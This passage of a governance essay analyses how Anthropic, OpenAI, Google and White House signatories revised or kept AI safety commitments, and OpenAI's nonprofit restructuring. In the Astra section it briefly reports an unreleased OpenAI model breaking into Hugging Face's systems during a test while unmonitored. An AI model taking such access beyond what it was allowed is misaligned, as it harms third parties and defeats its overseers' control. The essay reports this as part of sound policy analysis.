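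This concern about incentives seems right, and the timing makes it more than theoretical. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new version of its policy took effect, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old version's threshold for automating AI research. It had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not. This doesn't prove that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid the consequences, and a rewrite this long had presumably been under way for some time. A company can address the incentive problem by reducing the consequences of finding that a model has crossed a threshold, or by giving the decision to someone who doesn't bear those consequences. Anthropic mostly reduced the consequences, though it also added outside reviewers who can say publicly that it got the answer wrong.

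Defenders of the new version can also point out that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy and never hid this. But in the 2023 text Anthropic called its level 3 safeguards "difficult, binding constraints", so people could easily make the mistake of thinking the company had given up that right.

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and its chair Max Tegmark had criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Neither could veto Anthropic's February decision to drop a promise that might have slowed it down.

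### Did the old promise change anything?

There is some evidence that Anthropic's policy influenced the company and others. Anthropic says that it developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous questions and answers about biological and chemical weapons to comply with level 3 of the policy. It says that it applied the stricter safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the principles behind such frameworks informed laws in California, New York and the European Union.

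Most of this is the company's account of its own good behaviour, but the filters exist and the stricter safeguards took effect. An internal rule can clearly affect what a company does. Engineers need deadlines, and a requirement they must meet before launch is a better deadline than a general wish to be careful.

Anthropic also says that it could adopt the level 3 safeguards alone without an unreasonable burden, but might not be able to do the same at higher levels. This closely matches the table of pauses. The company kept its commitment while the burden was small, and revised it when it expected the burden to become very large. The cases it removed from the commitment are those where an outside check would have been most useful. The outcome followed the board's opinion, but the revision doesn't prove that the board lacked conviction, since a sincere board could believe that stopping alone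 would make the world more dangerous.

### Crossing the threshold in November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic announced, in documents for its stock market flotation, that it had met the AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares these documents. In a filing on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

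A day earlier, the company had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count expected as well as observed acceleration. Zinner thinks this is sensible, since by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast because they haven't seen it, and the company didn't say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. METR had already gone further in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), calling it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed the threshold.

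The finding somewhat supports the argument about incentives, because Anthropic declared a major threshold met less than nine months after it had made such a declaration much less burdensome. The law on misleading investors may also have encouraged Anthropic to be candid.

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if it crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. Under version 3.4, it must carry out the plans it made for this stage, such as the security research and the logging, and outside review becomes mandatory for heavily redacted reports on models past the threshold. The competitor clauses could also apply, but they would require Anthropic to delay only if it had clear evidence that no rival was close, or strong evidence that all the close rivals were careful. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications".

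On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also called for the government to block the training or release of models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which is roughly what Anthropic had promised to do voluntarily in 2023.

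This delay is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders are willing to slow down when no rule clearly requires it. It is also an example of a liberty to pause, because they chose when it would start and can choose when it ends. Outside pressure may have contributed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that criticism from the AI safety community had been growing. She also reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors evidently didn't punish the company for a delay of this length, though they might react differently to a year-long one.

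Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help develop later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers this absurdly short and compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing both measures, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Even if sincere, this promise leaves the decision to Anthropic, just as a benevolent master decides how to use his power.

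### The five questions

The table applies the five-question test to the first version of the policy and to version 3.4.

| Question | September 2023 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can change it? | The board | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who outside must consent? | Nobody, though the board consults the trust | Nobody, though the board consults the trust |
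| Who judges compliance? | Anthropic | Anthropic, with public comments from outside reviewers in some cases |
| Who can enforce it? | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company, under the policy itself |
| Who can contest a change before it takes effect? | The trust, when the board consults it | The trust, when the board consults it |

The clause on amending the policy has hardly changed. In 2023, revising the policy required "approval by the board of directors, following consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust" (LTBT). The wording in versions 3.0 and 3.4 is "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT". Anthropic's promise to publish changes is slightly weaker than it was. The company originally said that it would record any change in the published policy before acting on it. It now promises to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so people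 may first read about a change on the day it takes effect.

The policy has improved most in how compliance is judged. Outsiders now get regular risk reports and sometimes an independent opinion of them. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, though the review doesn't cover whether its decisions were safe. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, still decides what the policy means when it is unclear. Fewer of the commitments are now requirements, so there is also less compliance to judge.

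The trust's role is the hardest to classify. It is more independent of the company than any manager, and it elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, which may give it more influence than a right to be consulted would give it alone. Under version 3.4, Anthropic needs the trust's approval to choose a reviewer, or to go ahead with a model mainly because rivals are just as dangerous. But the board only has to consult the trust before amending the policy, so it could remove both of these powers without the trust's approval.

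## What became of other AI developers' safety promises?

Anthropic openly gave up its promise to pause and published its reasons, and it didn't need anyone's permission. Whether that is typical depends on what other developers did with their promises. A company can keep a promise, amend it, drop it or fail to meet it. A company that expects to fail by its own standard can avoid doing so by amending the promise first.

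OpenAI is the best comparison. It has published two versions of its safety framework, and in 2026 it had to apply the second to a model that reached the highest level of danger.

### OpenAI's limit on releases

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to rate its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself. OpenAI would rate each model with and without its safeguards. It wouldn't release a model that still scored above medium with safeguards on, and it would stop developing one that still scored critical.

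For example, a model that could help someone who had taken one undergraduate biology course make a biological weapon would rate high. OpenAI could release it only if safeguards brought the score down to medium on the same tests.

OpenAI repeated both limits in February 2025 in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which it wrote for an AI summit in Paris. It said the limits applied "currently" and that it would publish a revised framework later that year. It replaced both limits two months after the update.

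OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company release a model with high capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches critical capability, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing models rated above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk ones. This is accurate, but it makes the change sound bigger than it was. The old limit applied to the risk score with safeguards in place, so OpenAI could have released some highly capable models under either version. OpenAI also had a decent reason to change its method. It called rerunning the same tests on a safeguarded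 model "flawed", and a test score can't show whether the company would catch and ban a dangerous user.

The drawback is that outsiders can check a score more easily than a judgment that a risk is small enough. The critical forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the new structure is more sensible than the old one. But it objects that OpenAI doesn't say how confident the company has to be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

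OpenAI disclosed the revision in an appendix listing twelve changes, but some of the entries aren't very candid. It wrote that it was removing the levels "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. But medium had been the highest score at which it could release a model, as it had said in February.

In 2023 OpenAI also promised to test versions of its models specially trained for the misuse in question, to see the worst an attacker could achieve. By 2025 it mentioned this kind of training only as an example of what it might do before letting the public download a model. The closest entry in the list of changes describes this as providing "more detail" about testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told his followers that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though Goldman and Kahn report that he was happy overall to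 see the framework updated.

OpenAI lowered some thresholds and raised others. In 2023, one way for a model to count as critical at hacking was to find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects without human help. Since 2025, it has only had to do this in many well-protected critical systems, which is easier. The threshold for AI research rose. Under the 2023 text, a model was critical if it could do such research entirely by itself, such as by finding a way to double the efficiency of training. Under the 2025 text, it must either be a superhuman researcher or help OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

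### Dropping persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. In 2023 it had defined the critical level as an ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. It now argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of the risks needed a response from society. It said it would deal with them through its other policies, such as its restrictions on using its products for political campaigning.

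According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, OpenAI's recent models had already reached the medium risk level for persuasion. A rating one level higher would have blocked their release under the old rule.

An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended the decision, saying that persuasion is a vaguer danger than a chemical attack and is hard to test before release. That is a good argument about ordinary propaganda but a less convincing one about the critical level. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another critic's post, points out that no "society-level response" could deal with a model that persuasive. If such a model is very unlikely, OpenAI would have lost little by continuing to check for it. OpenAI has since listed harmful manipulation as a risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy new laws.

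### OpenAI's competitor clause

The 2025 revision also added a competitor clause. If another developer releases a model with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives four conditions:

1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements.
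3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Suppose a rival releases a model that will explain to anyone how to make a known pathogen. OpenAI could argue that criminals will use that model, so its own strict filters annoy biologists without protecting anybody. It could then loosen the filters, and if the argument was right, doing so would not make the world more dangerous.

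The fourth condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it would do little if the rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguards would be more protective. OpenAI would then be constrained mostly by the third condition, and the company itself decides whether it has met that condition. The requirement to announce an adjustment is more useful, because outsiders could at least dispute the company's reasoning.

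Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that nothing the company says about safety is "carved in stone". OpenAI had called the framework a living document from the start. But the limits it set on releases in 2023 didn't mention rivals, so a reader could reasonably have expected them to hold whatever rivals did.

OpenAI may also take rivals into account in its ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, assesses the safeguards for any release, it considers, among other things, the risk other companies' models already pose. OpenAI doesn't attach the four conditions to this step, so a competitor's carelessness could apparently affect a decision without any public announcement.

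Anthropic's competitor clauses set out when the company has to wait, while OpenAI's clause leaves its general duty in place and sets out when the company may relax it. For a critical model, OpenAI's text is stricter on paper than Anthropic's, because the duty to halt doesn't lapse just because a rival is close behind.

### A model reaches the critical level

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected, though it did not quite promise, to update its framework again before any of its models reached the threshold for critical capability. It did not do so in time. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, still using the 2025 definition, it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

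OpenAI slowed down, pausing any work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run and extended its monitoring, which added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. It said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays".

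OpenAI's decision to slow the release of its Astra model is some of the best evidence that a safety framework can restrain a company when restraint is expensive. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. But OpenAI had another reason to act, because a different unreleased model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. However, the two-week pause followed the breach and was partly meant to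 make OpenAI's research systems more secure. A company with no framework might have done the same after such an embarrassing breach.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI fully kept its promise to halt. Some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August under stricter controls. OpenAI could say that the duty to halt had not yet begun, because until September it had only been unable to rule out critical capability. By the time it made the formal finding, it had also specified the new safeguards, so it no longer had a reason to halt. This is a fair reading of the text, but it means that the company's strictest rule might never stop a project completely, as long as the safeguards are ready before the formal finding.

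OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company considered its Astra model safe enough to release. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on filters and monitoring to catch the attempts that got past the model, about one in twelve. It planned to give only selected testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first. The framework didn't require OpenAI to get an outside expert's agreement that this was enough, though an expert might have agreed.

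OpenAI also announced in August that it would extend the framework. In late September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" to turn its new training practices into rules. A company that writes the rules after seeing what its model can do will probably write better ones, but by then it also knows exactly how much it would give up by following each rule.

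In 2023 OpenAI made its Preparedness team responsible for testing models and reporting to the Safety Advisory Group. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026. But OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### Google tightened its rules

Google's recent changes have made its safety commitments more cautious. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google raised its security level for three types of dangerous capability. Google also added new tiers below its "red lines" for weapons of mass destruction and for misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. With these lower tiers, the company should notice earlier when a model is approaching a red line.

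On 30 September 2026, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. The following month, it published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which assesses the model under Google's framework and includes independent external testing.

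These changes suggest that developers sometimes tighten their rules as well as loosen them. But Google decided by itself to hold the model back, much as Anthropic had done with its own best model in April, and it could also lift that restriction by itself.

### Promises to the White House

Developers have also made joint promises to governments. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased models from theft and publish information about what their models could do.

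The companies made these promises to the White House, which could complain if they broke them, whereas a pledge to the public has no such recipient. The White House said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but it never set up a way to monitor whether they met them. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, and nobody formally cancelled the commitments after the Biden administration left office.

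In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' original wording, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from insiders. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about 76% of the scores. The whole team discussed the rest. A company got a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

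The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would want to copy. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. (Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual scores they report fit 17%.)

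Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, and most of the commitments didn't require disclosure. A company that scored zero may therefore have kept its promise, and it may have sensible reasons, such as security, for not disclosing how.

A high score can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they didn't make models that generate audio or images. Wang and colleagues also chose to give credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta therefore got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

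People can disagree even about a yes-or-no indicator. OpenAI lost points for not reporting its models' limitations or suitable uses, but it said in its February 2025 update that the reports it publishes with new models discuss both. OpenAI may have had a lower standard than the researchers did. The commitments didn't set a standard, so the researchers had to write their own criteria.

The study also can't show what difference the commitments made. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other signatories. The members may have taken the promises more seriously, but they are also large companies that build their own models, and some of the commitments hardly suited the other signatories. Forum members might have published much the same material without signing anything.

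### Why the Seoul promise is hard to break

In Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised not to develop or deploy models that are too dangerous, but each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them. When OpenAI replaced its medium limit in 2025, it also changed what its Seoul promise required, without breaking the promise or asking the governments that had received it. Anthropic's February 2026 revision had a similar effect.

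A company could still break the Seoul promise by releasing a model that exceeded its current thresholds, but it would have little reason to, because it could amend the thresholds first.

### Reasons and notice

Anthropic followed a fairly typical procedure in revising its commitments. Like OpenAI, it published its reasons and a list of changes, and neither company needed outside consent. Anthropic's revision was more drastic because it dropped its general duty to pause, while OpenAI kept a duty to pause for critical models.

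The two companies also gave different reasons. Anthropic mainly cited competition and the slow progress of regulation. In 2025 OpenAI gave mostly technical reasons, such as its greater experience and the need for safeguards that would work on more capable models. It also said it needed tests that could keep up with its more frequent model releases. This is a practical point, but OpenAI chose that pace, so it was partly adapting its safety rules to its own schedule.

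Outsiders had little chance to influence either decision. OpenAI gave about two months' notice of a revision and mentioned "refinements" to its thresholds, but didn't say it would remove the limit on releases or the persuasion category. It did rather better in August 2026, when it announced the next rewrite before finishing it and said it intended to involve external organisations. This could give outsiders some influence, though OpenAI didn't offer any of them a veto.

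### Do companies retreat when promises become costly?

The timing suggests they might. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. By June its models were approaching the high threshold for biology. OpenAI had therefore replaced the old limit shortly before it could have become a serious obstacle. Anthropic likewise dropped its duty to pause just as it was getting harder to show that its models were below a major threshold.

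Companies may have changed their rules because the rules were badly written. A company learns this when it first has to think about applying a rule, which is also when the rule starts to cost money, so the timing doesn't show whether the company was correcting a mistake or saving money. The direction of the changes is a little more informative, because a company that was only correcting mistakes should sometimes make its rules stricter. OpenAI did this with its hacking threshold and later applied the stricter wording to Astra. But it didn't replace its limit on releases with anything as firm.

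The study by Wang and colleagues gives mixed support to the idea that cost affects which promises companies keep. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Yet half of the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report security flaws, although firms of this size can surely afford such rewards. Companies also have a strong commercial interest in protecting their models from theft, but they scored worst on that commitment.

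The pauses of August 2026 are the main evidence that developers will keep their safety promises. OpenAI accepted delays and high monitoring costs when several rivals were close. However, the delay to its largest training run lasted only a few weeks, and no developer has yet shown that it would keep a promise that set it back a year.

Broken promises also attract more attention than kept ones. Journalists are more likely to report that OpenAI stopped testing for persuasion than that it published the test results it promised. The scores for the White House commitments help correct for this because the researchers checked every company on every commitment, whether or not anyone had complained. Companies that publish detailed frameworks also give critics more to compare. Nobody can catch a developer loosening a limit it never published, so OpenAI and Anthropic may look less reliable than companies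 that promised less.

### The five questions

The table applies the five-question test to OpenAI's framework and to the White House commitments.

| Question | OpenAI's framework (2025) | White House commitments (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can change it? | OpenAI's leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group, though the board can reverse its decisions | In practice, each company, since it faces no penalty for stopping |
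| Who outside must consent? | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who judges compliance? | OpenAI, with help from outside testers when it thinks this is warranted | Nobody officially, though researchers can compare public statements |
| Who can enforce it? | Under the framework itself, only OpenAI's board | Nobody |
| Who can contest a change before it takes effect? | Nobody outside the company | Nobody |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a weaker check than its name suggests. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, appoints its members for one-year terms and can overrule them or decide without them. OpenAI says the group can't block a decision by delaying it.

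OpenAI's board can reverse decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them. This makes the board the only body that could hold the company to its framework against its managers' wishes. How much this protects the public depends on who chooses the directors and whose interests they have to serve.

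## Who could stop OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's control?

OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to rewrite its safety framework in April 2025. But it was also trying to end its nonprofit's control of its business, and that required satisfying the attorneys general of two states. It eventually got a new structure, though not the one it had first announced. Outsiders have come closer to stopping OpenAI from dropping a founding constraint than they have with any other AI developer.

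### A charity with a company underneath

OpenAI's founders set it up as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), OpenAI pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to this purpose.

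A nonprofit can't sell shares, which made it hard for OpenAI to raise money. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but that the nonprofit controlled. Investors accepted a cap on their returns, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. With a cap of 100 times the investment, for example, someone who invested $1 million could get back at most $100 million. OpenAI also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from the technology that Microsoft, a major investor, had the right to use.

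On paper, the nonprofit's control was a strong restraint, because its directors owed their duty to the mission and could overrule or dismiss the people running the business.

### The board dismisses Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and some investors considered suing the board. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

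OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but they couldn't keep him out. Most of the company's value lay in its employees, who could quit and who sided with him. Employees and investors therefore acted as an external check on the board, but they had no duty to protect the public.

The directors who fired Sam Altman in November 2023 explained very little to the staff. A better-prepared board might have kept more of the staff's support and might have been able to make the removal last. But a board's veto is much weaker if the people it restrains can leave and take the business with them. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least that month, even though the nonprofit formally held a controlling interest.

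### The first plan and the reversal

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose. The new company would have controlled OpenAI's operations, and the nonprofit would have hired its own staff and done charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had no more control over the company than any other minority shareholder. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee, estimates from press reports that the nonprofit's stake would have been 9–19%.

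Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October after news of the plan came out. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. In April 2025 more than 50 organisations asked Bonta to halt the conversion, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. Critics wanted the nonprofit's assets to go to an independent charity. Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit insurer, had set a precedent when it moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

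On 5 May 2025 OpenAI changed its plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it told Bonta that the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus. According to *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI also told him that many potential investors had stayed away because of the nonprofit's role.

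It is unclear how far the attorneys general forced this reversal. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes it to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, but it is a press release from Jennings's own office, which has a reason to credit her. OpenAI's leaders also had a selfish reason to keep the nonprofit in charge, since directors are safer in their jobs when a hostile buyer can't outvote them. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk.

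OpenAI said publicly what it wanted, two officials with the power to sue objected, and it adopted a different plan. No outsider had that kind of influence over the frameworks. But neither official formally refused OpenAI's first plan, so this isn't a clear case of a developer that wanted to drop a commitment and couldn't.

### Why a state official can intervene

Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they exist to benefit humanity. Unlike the other two, OpenAI started as a charity, so state officials have a say in whether it keeps to its purpose.

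A charity holds its assets for a stated purpose, and its directors can't simply decide to use them for something else. It has no shareholders who could sue the directors, and its beneficiaries may be too numerous to organise, so the law makes the state responsible for enforcement. California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets there, even if they are incorporated in another state. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

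Tom could hold Maya to her promise, but most pledges that developers make to the public have no recipient who can do the same. Charity law addresses this by letting an attorney general, such as Jennings, act on everyone's behalf. However, humanity can't tell Jennings whether to enforce a pledge, whereas Tom could make that decision himself.

A member of the public can't easily take over her role either. In California, a private person who wants to sue on the state's behalf needs the attorney general's permission, known as relator status. Bonta's office denied Musk that status, as OpenAI told a federal court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The organisations that petitioned Bonta also couldn't force him to act.

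### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. California's attorney general, Bonta, had signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the nonprofit the day before. Delaware's, Jennings, issued a statement of no objection with similar conditions. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with the same mission.

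On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI had to put this rule in its certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document. In other decisions, directors can weigh the mission against profit. Not For Private Gain faults the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where mission and profit could easily conflict.

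The Foundation also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release even if a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company therefore can't avoid these orders by loosening its safety framework. The exact scope of this power is unclear because it depends partly on a board document from September 2024 that OpenAI hasn't published. The Foundation can change the committee's authority, but it must warn Bonta before making any material change.

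Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, and so can shareholders by a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in twelve months. The Foundation received 26% of the shares. If each share carries one vote, removing a director whom the Foundation supported would take about 90% of the other shareholders' votes (66.7 ÷ 74). If the Foundation sold shares until it held only 10%, the threshold would fall to about 74%.

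Most of the Foundation's directors can also sit on the company's board. The chair of the safety committee can't, and the memorandum gave the Foundation a year to ensure that at least one other director wasn't on both boards. Directors who sit on both must take annual training on their separate duties.

Bonta gets at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to certain changes, including a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, and a material reduction in the Foundation's special rights. He can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Jennings also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance. But the memorandum doesn't let Bonta veto the changes he is notified of, so he would have to persuade the Foundation to reject one he opposed or go to court.

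The memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing. But its terms on control apply only while the Foundation holds a special class of shares, called Class N, which the Foundation's board may decide to give up. The Foundation would presumably have to notify Bonta first, and its directors would have to show that the decision served the mission. While the Foundation holds these shares, its control doesn't depend on how much of the company it owns. Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the company's board.

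If the parties disagree, a court in San Francisco decides. The memorandum sets no fines for a breach and doesn't require OpenAI to undo the restructuring. However, Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that what OpenAI had told him was accurate, and he waived none of his legal rights. He could try to reopen the matter if he found that OpenAI had misled him.

### What the nonprofit gave up

The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three structures.

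| Feature | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | A minority shareholder's rights | Appointing directors and approving safety decisions |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the Foundation's powers over safety and directors |
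| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

When the deal closed, the Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft, which also had the power to block the restructuring, received about 27%, worth $135 billion. Employees and other investors held the remaining roughly 47%.

The nonprofit also lost its claim to profits above the caps. Whether this was a bad deal depends on how well OpenAI does. If it is moderately successful, no investor reaches the cap, and a 26% share is much better than 2%. If it is enormously successful, the old arrangement could have been worth far more. Obsolete describes a scenario, based on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Most of that would have gone to the nonprofit under the caps, while a 26%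 share would be worth about $8 trillion. The Foundation would also receive some extra shares, which it is due if the company's value grows at least tenfold in 15 years.

That valuation is highly speculative, but the caps were designed for such outcomes. Altman argued that the caps made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did when there were many strong competitors. Obsolete replies that investors would have had little reason to fight the caps if they hadn't expected to reach them.

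The profit caps matter to safety as well as to charity, because they limited what investors could gain from a very risky strategy. Removing them strengthened the profit motive that the new safety terms are supposed to restrain. Not For Private Gain raises a related concern about the Foundation's right to extra shares, which depends on the company growing tenfold within 15 years. This condition would give the directors who decide whether to halt a release a financial reason, on the Foundation's behalf, to hurry.

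### Is the nonprofit still in control?

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said when the deal closed that the nonprofit remained in control and now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), summarising a New York Times report, puts the nonprofit's assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025. The nonprofit had about $14 million on hand at the start of that year.

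The coalition Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". It says OpenAI can still build AGI safely and for everyone's benefit, but has lost some of the safeguards that kept it from doing otherwise. Its main doubt is about the directors. When the deal closed, all but one of them sat on both the Foundation's board and the company's, so the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors was largely a power to dismiss its own members.

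The coalition welcomed the requirement that the company adopt the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. In the Charter, OpenAI promises that if a careful project with good values comes close to building AGI before it does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. But the company's certificate of incorporation doesn't include this promise, so the coalition thinks it isn't legally binding.

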